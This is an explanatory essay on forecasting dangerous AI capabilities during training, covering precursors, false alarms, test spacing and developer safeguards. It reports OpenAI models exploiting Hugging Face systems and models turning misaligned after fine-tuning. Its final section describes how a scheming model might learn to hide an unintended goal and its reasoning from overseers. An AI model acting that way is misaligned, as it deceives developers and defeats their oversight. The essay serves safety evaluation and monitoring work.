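*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives an example with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught three small language models to perform each operation perfectly but never showed them the two combined. Each model then tried each of 150 combined problems 64 times and never succeeded.

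All three models then went through the same reinforcement learning. Afterwards, Gemma-3-1B solved an average of 48 per cent of the problems on the first attempt, while the two Qwen models still solved none. Before this training, all three models had scored perfectly on the individual operations and zero on the combined problems, so these scores could not be used to predict which model would learn to combine the operations.

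Training logs later showed that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the 150 test problems were equally hard, Gemma had a 0.3 per cent chance of solving each one in that many attempts. The chance that it would solve none of them was 0.997^150, or about 64 per cent. A larger test would probably have found the rare successes, but testers would have needed a reason to run one.

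Testing the parts of an ability separately can also make the ability seem further away than it is. Qu trained other models on the first operation alone, then showed them 300 examples that combined it with a second. The models used the second operation correctly in some combined problems but scored at or near zero on it alone. Reinforcement learning raised their success on combined problems to between 17 and 40 per cent. A tester who checked only the separate operations would have concluded that these models lacked a skill they needed for the combined problems.

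The experiment used small models and artificial problems, so its percentages are weak evidence about leading models. It still shows that developers can know exactly what the intermediates are and measure them without knowing whether the ability will follow.

Liu and colleagues were more successful at predicting how scores on composite tasks would change during training, explaining on average between 68 and 84 per cent of the variation in most of their models. Their method compares a model's internal activity on different tasks, using only prompts that the model has already answered correctly. It then estimates the missing score at each checkpoint from the scores on other tasks at that same checkpoint. The method can therefore estimate how scores on an unmeasured task changed during training, but it has not predicted an ability that no model yet has.

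### Models and the people who build them

Findings about human innovation apply much more directly to the AI research community than to a model in training, because researchers are people who copy, combine and improve methods. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe AI research this way in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, built on years of earlier work on recurrent networks and attention.

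An invention by researchers can change every later model that uses it. For example, training models to reason at length helped make o3 far more capable than GPT-4o. Checkpoints from GPT-4o's pretraining could not have shown researchers developing that method. A sudden difference between two generations of models can therefore come from gradual research progress, some of it unpublished, even if neither model learned anything abruptly.

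AI agents that rewrite their own software are more like the research community than like a model in training. Zhang and colleagues built a coding agent that repeatedly modified its own code while the language model inside it stayed the same. After 80 rounds, its score on a set of programming tasks had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The system archived every version that could still edit code, and any of them could become the parent of a new one. Two of the best version's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. A control system that always built on its latest working version did worse. The archive preserved versions that did not look promising at the time, as a varied population does in human culture.

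### Which lessons carry over

The finding that some abilities depend on others carries over best to learned agents, because the dependence comes from the task rather than the learner. An agent that can't find a fact in a text can't reliably answer questions that require it, just as a toolmaker without a cutting edge can't carve a shaft. The finding about combination also carries over, since people and models can both have the parts of a new capability without combining them, and the capability may appear quickly once they do.

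Widely spaced observations cause the same problem for checkpoints as for stone tools. Twenty changes, each as quick as the rise of copying in the Pythia models, could happen in sequence between two of the checkpoints that Liu and colleagues examined.

The ratio of tweaks to leaps in human culture does not apply to learned agents. Every parameter update within a training run is small, so there is no comparable ratio. Among systems that search for better programs, success rates depend on the set-up. In *AgentGA* (2026), where AI agents inherit and revise earlier solutions, 53 per cent of 2,156 experiments beat the parent solution. In one search in *Organon* (2026), 38 of 100 candidates beat their parent. Large structural changes did badly in that search, so the agent running it limited their size. MathWorks entrants succeeded far less often, but they had to beat the best program so far, which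 is usually harder than beating a parent.

Timescales do not carry over either, since millennia in the stone tool record cannot be converted into training steps. Agents that started from nothing took over a million times as many games to build shelters as agents with a pretrained model, even though both played versions of hide-and-seek. To estimate how quickly a capability might appear, developers need measurements from models with similar prior knowledge and training.

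## Which early signs give warning

Even a sign measured in very similar models is a useful warning only if it appears early enough for people to act on it and rarely appears in models that never gain the ability (a low false alarm rate). It also needs to give a forecast interval with good coverage, which is the share of runs in which the ability arrives inside the interval. The interval must be narrow enough to plan around, because "at some point during training" covers every run that gains the ability.

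*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) sets similar requirements for warnings of tipping points, or abrupt shifts in a system. It argues that a forecast needs a finite time horizon so that people can check it, and that forecasters should work out the consequences of acting on a false alarm and of missing a real event.

The rarer an ability is, the larger the share of warnings that will be false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training runs will produce the ability, and a warning sign appears in 45 of those runs and in 10 per cent of the other 950. That makes 95 false alarms, so only 45 of the 140 warnings, about a third, are correct. A sign this reliable might justify an extra day of testing, but probably not abandoning a run.

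Researchers often judge a sign by its correlation with the time an ability arrives, which can hide all of these problems. Suppose three runs gain an ability at steps 6,000, 6,500 and 7,000. One sign appears 1,000 steps before each arrival and another appears 10 steps before. Both signs put the runs in the right order, so both have a perfect rank correlation, but only the earlier one leaves time to act. The calculation also leaves out every run in which the ability never arrives, so it can't reveal false alarms.

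### Thirty runs with the same settings

Howe found a real case of this in 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. The models learned an artificial language in which some passages repeat, and Howe tracked when they became able to copy those passages. Howe counted the ability as present once a model's loss on repeated text was at least 2 units lower than on the text's first appearance, at two measurements in a row. The models met this criterion between training steps 5,650 and 7,400.

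Copying depends on an attention head that looks at the preceding token. Howe used the strength of this head as one warning sign, with a warning threshold of 0.10. The other sign was the training loss, with a warning when it fell to 2.077. Howe chose the loss threshold after seeing the results, to make the loss as good a warning sign as possible.

Both signs, the head and the loss, had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the arrival of copying. Howe had planned to compare them by rank correlation alone, which would have shown a tie, but their lead times differed. The head gave a median lead time of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the time copying took to arrive, and never less than 825 steps. The loss gave a median of 50 steps, and in the worst case its warning came 25 steps after copying had arrived, so it detected the change as it happened rather than forecasting it.

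Howe turned the head's warning into a forecast by measuring how much the lead time varied across 15 of the runs. This gave an interval about 300 steps wide that should contain 90 per cent of arrivals. All 15 arrivals in the remaining runs fell within it. A method with a true coverage of 90 per cent would capture all 15 about one time in five (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21), so the result is consistent with 90 per cent coverage but doesn't show that the true coverage is higher.

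### Runs in which the ability could not form

Measuring a false alarm rate requires runs in which the ability never develops, and Howe had to create them. Howe trained ten models on the same language without repeated passages, so they had nothing to learn copying from. Five more models had only one layer, which is too few for the mechanism to form. None of the 15 produced a warning. In the ten trained without repetition, the head's score never rose above 0.061.

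Contrary to Howe's expectation, the head did not form in those ten runs, because in this language looking one token back helps only with copying. In Howe's second language, where it also helps with ordinary prediction, the head formed between steps 650 and 4,400 in all ten runs where copying could not form, giving a false alarm each time.

A slight rise in the copying score alone also gave false alarms, in two runs out of ten. Howe then required both signs at the same measurement, which gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten other runs that did learn to copy, the combined sign appeared in exactly the same order as copying did, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. The head can form for other reasons and the score can rise briefly by chance, but the two presumably seldom coincide unless copying will soon follow.

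Howe calls these false alarm rates "certified", which is a strong word for so few runs. A sign with a true false alarm rate of 26 per cent would still give no false alarms in ten blocked runs about one time in twenty. Across all the experiments, an appropriate sign gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent.

### A forecast in proportion to the time elapsed

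The tests so far used settings Howe already knew. For a stricter test, Howe fixed the rule in advance (a warning at 0.10, then copying between 825 and 1,125 steps later) and applied it once to new runs. In the first set, which used wider models and less repetition, copying appeared within that interval in all ten runs. In the second set, which used a new language of the same general type, it did in nine of ten runs. The rule gave no false alarms in six new blocked runs, three for each set.

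The fixed delay worked only because these changes had hardly affected how long copying took to appear. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, the gap between the warning and copying became 2.27 times as long, or roughly 2,200 steps, which is far outside the interval. Halving the amount of text per step had almost the same effect.

What stayed roughly constant was the proportion. In 80 runs across all the settings, the warning came at a median of 84.3 per cent of the time copying took to arrive. Since 1 ÷ 0.843 ≈ 1.19, the rule is

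arrival time ≈ 1.19 × time of the precursor.

If the precursor appears at step 10,000, the forecast puts the ability's arrival near step 11,900. Howe's interval runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's time, or from step 11,100 to step 13,600. Developers would have between 1,100 and 3,600 steps to respond. If the ability had not appeared by step 13,600, the forecast would have failed.

The later a precursor appears, the more warning it gives. A precursor at step 1,000 gives only about 190 steps of warning, while one at step 100,000 gives about 19,000. If a run keeps a steady pace and the precursor appears on day 30, the capability would arrive around day 36, and probably between days 33 and 41.

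Howe noticed the proportion only after looking at the 80 runs, then tested it on five new runs with a learning rate not used in the earlier ones. In all five, the ability arrived inside the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the precursor's time. This is encouraging, but five runs are few, and a rule that held only 55 per cent of the time would still succeed on all five about one time in twenty. Nobody has yet explained why the proportion is about 84 per cent, so there is little reason to expect the same number for other abilities.

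### From small models to dangerous abilities

The forecasts cover one ability with a well-understood mechanism, in two-layer models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, and Howe states that the results do not establish a method for leading models. In public checkpoints from three larger model families, the head also forms before copying appears. These checkpoints can't be used to test the timing for individual seeds, because each configuration has only one run.

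A developer who wanted to forecast a dangerous ability in this way would first need a precursor, and researchers know of none for most of the abilities that worry them. Reading information out of a model's internal activity is not enough to find one because, as Kendiukhov points out, a successful reading shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. The developer would also need many comparable runs, including some in which the ability could not form. Howe suggests making these by removing the training data the ability requires. That should be possible at any scale in principle, although each extra run would be extremely expensive at the largest scale.

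A warning system can also stop working when developers change how they train. Howe studied this in small image-recognition networks that grok, succeeding on new examples only after a long delay. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, with false alarms kept at or below 5 per cent. When Howe changed the training to hold the overall size of the parameters fixed, the median warning fell to zero, because the change disrupted the measurements that had kept false alarms down. A simpler sign still gave thousands of steps of warning, but it was more likely to give false alarms on similar-looking runs that did not grok.

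### Long warnings and accurate detectors

Other internal signs can do well on one of the three properties and badly on another. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) updates a network on one batch of training examples and then another, repeats this from the same starting point in the opposite order, and measures how far apart the two results are. A warning occurs when this difference, adjusted for the size of the updates, exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum.

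In three runs that differed only in their seed, networks learned to track how deeply brackets are nested. The lead times were long, from 17 to 98 per cent of the time a network took to grok, but they varied so much that it is hard to forecast from them when grokking will happen.

| Warning (step) | Grokking (step) | Grokking time ÷ warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 13,500 | 29,000 | 2.1 |
| 9,000 | 32,000 | 3.6 |
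| 1,000 | 44,000 | 44 |

The earliest warning came in the run that took longest. A developer who saw a warning at step 1,000 would have known very little about when to expect the change. Xu found a strong relationship between lead time and grokking time across a wide range of learning rates, but part of it is built in, because the lead time is nearly the whole grokking time when a warning comes very early.

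Xu also altered the training to raise or lower the measure. Mild increases made networks grok sooner on two tasks, and suppressing it delayed or prevented grokking on all three, so it probably plays some part in the process. That doesn't mean it accurately predicts when grokking will happen. It could also give false alarms, since Xu mentions earlier networks that never grokked although the measure grew 30 to 50 times, enough to pass the tenfold part of the warning rule.

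The opposite case is an accurate sign that gives little advance warning. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trains on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal activity of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along seven directions, which represent traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They used these measurements to estimate how often each checkpoint would give misaligned answers, and called a checkpoint dangerous if the rate was above 6 per cent.

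The monitor missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. Given one dangerous and one safe checkpoint picked at random, it would give the dangerous one the higher estimate about 99 per cent of the time. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous, its median lead time was zero. It flagged the change at least one checkpoint early in four runs, at the checkpoint where it happened in 16, and late in four.

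All five of the wrongly flagged checkpoints came from runs that later became dangerous. The flags are errors for a detector, which has to describe the model as it is now, but correct warnings for a forecaster. Anyone reporting a false alarm rate therefore has to state whether it counts checkpoints or whole runs.

Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor, which needs little compute, to decide when to run behavioural tests that need much more. A lead time of zero is acceptable for that purpose. The monitor also needs recalibration. One version missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter model until the researchers refitted it to that model, and it then missed 16 per cent.

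### Partial credit from expert solutions

Developers who don't know an ability's mechanism can look for early signs in a model's answers. Partial credit can reveal improvement that an all-or-nothing score hides, but it is hard to award when all the model's attempts are useless. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the model an expert-written solution and measuring how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given the previous ones.

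They calculated 80 such measures. One was how often the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, with some kinds of token weighted more than others. They used checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a public model, up to step 80,000 to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million. Forecasts from these measures had an average error of 0.024, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, compared with 0.059 for forecasts from the loss and 0.055 for forecasts from the amount of training.

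The new method gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues had to select a measure for each test, and no single measure was best on all of them. All the forecasts are for one model answering fairly simple questions. The method has not been tested on runs in which an ability never appears, so its false alarm rate is unknown. To forecast a dangerous ability, someone would also have to write expert solutions to dangerous tasks and keep them secure.

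Another approach is to replace the hard test with easier ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work in which early scores on simpler tasks helped predict later abilities in larger models. It also cites a study of BIG-Bench tasks which found that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but still partly predictable.

### Fine-tuning as a forecast

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, can reveal an ability before ordinary prompting does. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this effect to develop one of the first methods for forecasting abilities that no current model shows. When every available model does no better than guessing on a test, the method tries to predict the pretraining loss at which a future model would begin to improve.

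They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of task data. With more data, scores began to rise at weaker checkpoints, which have a higher loss. They described the scores by

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, *B* is the score before any improvement and *A* is the rate of improvement afterwards. *E* is the loss at which improvement starts. It depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*, according to

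*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

The researchers estimated *k*, *α* and *C* from the fine-tuned models. To get a forecast for a model without fine-tuning, they then set *D* to the small number of examples a tester would put in a prompt.

The researchers checked their forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On a general knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems, they could forecast when improvement would start using models trained with about a quarter of the computation required. On two other language tests, they needed models trained with about half the computation required. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. That margin is fairly generous, because in their own forecast for a hard programming test, the losses of a model with 70 billion parameters and one with about 325 billion differed by 0.15.

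This forecast has become less useful since 2024 because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. A forecast based on loss can therefore miss a new ability altogether. Fine-tuning is still a good way to find out what a model can almost do. If a few hundred examples are enough to produce an ability, it would be unwise to rely on an ordinary test that doesn't detect it.

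A fine-tuned model may have learned the skill from the new examples instead of revealing one it already had, and Snell and colleagues leave open which happens. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that have to combine many different skills, and dangerous abilities may often require such combinations.

### Testing a long task in parts

For long tasks, testers can measure the parts separately. Suppose developers want to know whether an agent could organise a school trip to a museum. They might split the job into four parts:

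1. Find a day when both the museum and a coach are free.
2. Book them within the budget.
3. Write to the parents.
4. Rebuild the plan after the coach company cancels.

For each test, the testers supply everything the earlier parts should have produced. The letter-writing test starts with a correct date and booking, so an agent that can't make bookings can still try to write the letter.

If the agent succeeds at the four parts 90, 80, 95 and 60 per cent of the time, and its failures are independent, it will complete the job 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 41 per cent of the time. Perfect letters would raise this only to 43 per cent, but rebuilding the plan successfully 90 per cent of the time instead of 60 would raise it to 62 per cent. The component scores therefore show which improvement to watch for. *Position* (2026), a paper on tests of coding agents, compares this to software engineering,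 where testing a complete program is more realistic but doesn't show which component failed.

A similar calculation works fairly well on real research tasks. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how an AI research system did on 40 projects, each with 8 to 17 required items, such as running a comparison or testing for statistical significance. The system met 416 of the 507 items, or 82 per cent, but completed only four projects in full. If failures were independent, the expected completion rate for an average project of 12.7 items would be 0.82^12.7, or about 8 per cent, which is about three of the 40 projects.

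Earlier agents met up to about 70 per cent of the items and completed at most 3 per cent of the projects. By the same formula, a system would have to meet about 95 per cent of the items to complete half of the projects. Anyone who followed only completed projects would have seen a rise from 3 to 10 per cent and might have thought that half was still distant. Judging by the component scores, meeting another 13 per cent of the items could be enough to get there.

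### What a record of failures can prove

When an agent fails every component test, the implications depend on whether it keeps its progress after a failure in real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that starts again after each failure with one that keeps its progress. Suppose a task has four parts, and the agent has 20 attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of completing a part. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing the task is at most about 0.01 per cent. If it keeps each completed part, it needs only four successes in 20 attempts, and its chance is about 1.6 per cent, roughly 150 times higher.

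The same test results can therefore cover many attempts or only a few, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests on each of a task's four parts, and developers want 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1 per cent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the results justify that confidence for at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps it. Many practical tasks are closer to the second case, because an agent can save files and return to them.

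The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests. The tests can't confirm this. In real use, the agent might learn from its failures, get help from a user or find a route that skips one of the parts.

### When every part is present but the whole is missing

An agent can also pass every component test and still fail the whole task. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which researchers taught language models separate operations on strings of digits, such as moving the first digit to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. Each skill was a small block of learned input, and the models themselves did not change. Most skills worked almost perfectly on their own.

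When a model had to apply two operations in a single answer, its average accuracy was at most 6.4 per cent. When it could write out the result of the first and apply the second in another answer, accuracy was between 88 and 100 per cent. Even when two skills had been trained to work together, each depended on the exact version of the other. In one model, replacing one of the two with a separately learned block for the same operation reduced median accuracy from 98 to 12.7 per cent, although the replacement worked well alone.

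These were artificial skills that the researchers added to fairly small models, but models have a milder form of the problem with ordinary knowledge. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested whether models that know who wrote a book and when that author was born can go directly from the book's title to the author's birth year. Across several such tasks, they counted how often a model failed the combination when it got both steps right. The failure rate fell from 72 per cent for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent for the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. It was 49 per cent for GPT-4o but 18 per cent for o4-mini, a model from the same period that reasons before it answers.

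A model may have all the skills a task requires but fail to combine them because it has no room to write down intermediate results, has never practised the skills together, or lacks tools that connect them. Developers can fix the first and last of these problems without further training. Testers who find that a model has all the component skills should therefore try the whole task with written reasoning and suitable tools before concluding that the model can't do it. If they don't, the component scores may be their only warning, and they will have only until someone else tries it to prepare.

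## What testing at stages of training can and cannot achieve

Developers can test a model at any checkpoint, but they learn nothing between tests, and training usually continues while they study the results. A precursor therefore helps only if they can find it and respond before the capability it signals appears.

### How often developers need to test

In the worst case, a warning sign appears just after one test and nobody sees it until the next. Suppose tests are *I* steps apart, training advances *T* steps while developers run a test and analyse it, and it advances another *R* steps while they respond. If the lead time is *L*, they can be sure of responding in time only if

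*I* + *T* + *R* < *L*.

In small models, Howe's combined sign of copying gave a median lead time of 1,900 steps. Suppose testing and responding together take 600 steps. If developers test every 500 steps, they finish responding at most 1,100 steps after the sign appears, with at least 800 steps to spare. If they test every 2,000 steps, they may finish 2,600 steps after it appears, which is 700 steps too late. They finish in time only if a test falls within 1,300 steps of the sign appearing (1,900 − 600), which has a 65 per cent chance (1,300 ÷ 2,000).

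Some runs give less warning than the median, so a careful developer would plan for the shortest plausible warning. If that were 1,000 steps, testing every 500 steps would still leave a one-in-five chance of responding too late.

More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a run of 100,000 steps with a test every 500 steps has an 87 per cent chance of at least one. With a test every 2,000 steps, the chance is about 40 per cent. Developers could wait for two positive tests in a row, which would cut the 87 per cent to about 2 per cent but add another 500 steps to the delay. The longest delay in the example would then be 500 + 500 + 600 = 1,600 steps, still within the 1,900.

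Pausing the run while analysing a result removes *T* and *R* from the condition, but it leaves expensive hardware idle. If lead times grow in proportion to the time elapsed, as they did in Howe's models, tests can be further apart later in a run.

### How good the tests need to be

These calculations assume that a test always detects a sign that is present. If it does so only 70 per cent of the time, testing every 500 steps still gives about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the sign in time, because two or three tests fall within the 1,300 useful steps. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent. With a test every 2,000 steps, the chance is about 46 per cent (0.65 × 0.70).

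However, errors at different checkpoints are often not independent. A prompt that fails to bring out an ability at one checkpoint will probably fail at the next too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model in which test results persist in this way. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and estimate how dangerous an AI model is by the most severe level any test has detected. They assume that tests can miss a danger but never give a false alarm.

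If tests detect dangers at a constant rate *k* per unit of the scale, the chance of missing a model that is *d* units past a threshold is

*e*^(−*kd*).

In their example, the scale runs to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems become one unit more dangerous each time step. With *k* = 2, testers detect the crossing half a unit late on average. With *k* = 0.5, they detect it about one and a half units late, if they detect it at all. Bova and colleagues then let the rate fall to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The table gives the chance that testers still haven't noticed the crossing when systems reach level 10.

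| Quality of the tests | *k* = 2 | *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every level | Less than 0.01% | 8% |
| Falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |

Because results persist, repeating the same tests more often can't change these percentages. It only helps testers notice sooner what the tests can detect. Better tests for severe dangers do change the percentages. Real tests probably fall between the two assumptions, since a model's answers vary by chance between attempts, but a flaw in a task's design affects every attempt.

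Wide spacing between tests causes a different problem in this model. With *k* = 0.5, testers have a 39 per cent chance of detecting a system one unit past the threshold and an 86 per cent chance of detecting one four units past it. Someone who tests rarely may therefore still get a clear result, but only when the system is far past the threshold.

Bova and colleagues also examine where testers should spend a limited budget. If they test only for dangers close to the current estimate, the estimate falls further behind. If they test only around the threshold, they don't see systems approaching it and have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. That advice seems sensible, but their numbers are illustrative. They looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that real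 detection rates would be hard to work out from them.

### Gradual and sudden arrivals

Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a score of 50 per cent, and developers plan to act at 20 per cent. If the score climbs evenly from 0 to 50 over 10,000 steps, they have 6,000 steps between the two levels. If it makes the same climb in 300 steps, they have 180, and a test every 2,000 steps has a 9 per cent chance of falling in that gap. A known precursor could give them more time in either case.

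| | Known precursor | No known precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual arrival | The precursor and the rising score both give warning, so tests can be fairly far apart | The rising score gives warning if testers award partial credit |
| Sudden arrival | Only the precursor gives warning, so the spacing has to fit its lead time | Tests can show only that the ability has arrived |

Testing at stages of training helps most when an ability arrives suddenly after a known precursor, because developers would otherwise have no warning. For a gradual ability, a few well-designed tests may be enough, and the previous generation of models may already have shown most of the trend. When an ability arrives suddenly without a precursor, even very frequent tests give hardly any warning. In the example, developers who needed 600 steps to test and respond would be too late however often they tested.

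Researchers know of no precursor for most of the dangerous abilities, so the right-hand column usually applies. Developers also can't be sure which row applies, because an ability that improved gradually from one model to the next may still arrive abruptly within a single training run, as copying did in the Pythia models.

### Margins and limits set in advance

Developers can leave a safety margin by acting while a model still scores below the dangerous level. The margin must be at least as large as the most the score could rise before they finish responding. If the score rises by at most one point every 100 steps, the 500-step schedule above needs a margin of 11 points, because up to 1,100 steps may pass. The 2,000-step schedule needs 26 points. A larger margin can therefore make up for less frequent testing.

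If a model's score can go from zero to the dangerous level between two tests, no safety margin on the score is large enough, and developers need precautions that take effect before any test result. For example, they could keep every model above a certain size off the internet from the first day of training. Limits on pretraining loss would also apply before anyone had found a particular dangerous ability.

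While OpenAI was developing its Astra model in August 2026, preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls before it was certain, and continued testing. *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold.

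OpenAI dates its first assessment to 7 August, so if it had waited for a firm conclusion, it would have kept weaker controls for about 25 more days. More tests in August might have shortened that period, but acting on a doubtful result protected the company throughout.

Acting early delayed OpenAI's training. Partly because of Astra, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. If Astra had turned out to be well below the threshold, some of that delay would have been unnecessary.

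### The value of finding out late

Even if tests give no advance warning of a new capability, they limit how long people work with a model without knowing it has that capability. With the same 600 steps for testing and responding, tests 500 steps apart limit this period to at most 1,100 steps, with an average of 850. Tests 2,000 steps apart limit it to at most 2,600 steps, with an average of 1,600.

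Developers can also use saved checkpoints to find out afterwards when an ability appeared. Suppose a test at step 40,000 finds an ability that was missing at step 38,000, and the developers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They can test the checkpoint from step 39,000, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five tests are enough to show which two neighbouring checkpoints the ability appeared between, if it did not disappear and return. The developers can then look at what the model was learning at the time, or restart from a checkpoint that lacked the ability.

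Late discovery matters because a model can do harm long before its release. In 2026, OpenAI models exploited systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Developers' staff may also use a model for months before customers can.

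An example from July 2026 shows how restricting early use of a model can limit the possible damage from failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on open-ended problems for long periods. A limited number of staff used it and encountered new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

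Developers can shorten the delay further by monitoring a model continuously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage system in which small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

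A pause could therefore follow about an hour after the monitoring system first finds a problem, whereas tests at checkpoints may be days apart. But monitoring detects only what a model attempts, so an ability it never uses can go unnoticed. For example, a model that could break into a well-protected network may spend an entire run solving mathematics problems. Tests at checkpoints are still necessary to find such abilities.

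OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers. Inference, which means running a model to produce output, is only part of training, so monitoring adds less than 20 per cent to the total training compute. If a reinforcement learning run used 60 per cent of its compute to generate attempts, monitoring all of them would add about 12 per cent to the total.

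### What companies and laws require

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how its members look for dangerous abilities, with three kinds of assessment:

- A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think prevents people from causing serious harm, such as laboratory technique.
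- A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of a harmful project in a safe form, with and without the model's help.

Developers can use the less demanding comparisons to decide which models need fuller assessments. The right time to test depends on the type of risk, how much larger the new model is than the last, and how easily the developer could reverse a release. The guidance also recommends leading indicators, early measurements that help identify which training runs deserve closer study. It notes that early tests are not always useful, since a benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet been fine-tuned.

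The law also increasingly affects this testing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how its practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act. This framework depends on legal thresholds for training computation, whereas the company's Preparedness Framework does not. Training computation has become a weaker guide to a model's ability, so a company that waited for a model to reach a legal threshold could start testing too late.

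OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with different safeguards for each. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). For internal use, it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely. For external release, it protects against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. Containment during research is set in advance, so it doesn't depend on a test finding a problem first.

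OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments for safety like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that they are harder to make for AI, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

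### Capabilities and dispositions

When to test a model depends on whether the test is for a capability, which is something the model can do, or a disposition, which is something it tends to do. A capability usually lasts until the end of training, so a good test of the finished model should find it, though perhaps too late. But a bad disposition may be easy to see halfway through a run and almost impossible to see at the end.

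Apollo Research is most concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a 2026 post, it argues that a scheming model can escape detection at the end of training only if it is both good at judging when it can misbehave without being caught and too obscure in its reasoning for people to work out what it would do in other situations.

A model probably wouldn't have both of these properties from the start. Suppose long reinforcement learning gives it an unintended goal, and some tasks reward it more for hiding that goal. The model would first have to work out that hiding the goal earns more reward, and it would probably write down some of that reasoning. As training rewarded this behavior, the model could learn to hide the goal without writing anything about it. The written reasoning of an intermediate checkpoint would then contain evidence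 that the final model's lacked.

The post's author thinks that scheming, if it arises, would more likely than not be detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect afterwards. Nobody has yet observed this, and the judgement assumes that developers have not already made the written reasoning unreliable, for example by training the model to produce reasoning that looks good to a grader. A model might also take on a deceptive character from its pretraining text and never need to spell out a plan. Apollo Research expects that such a model would still make obvious mistakes before it learned what its overseers could see.

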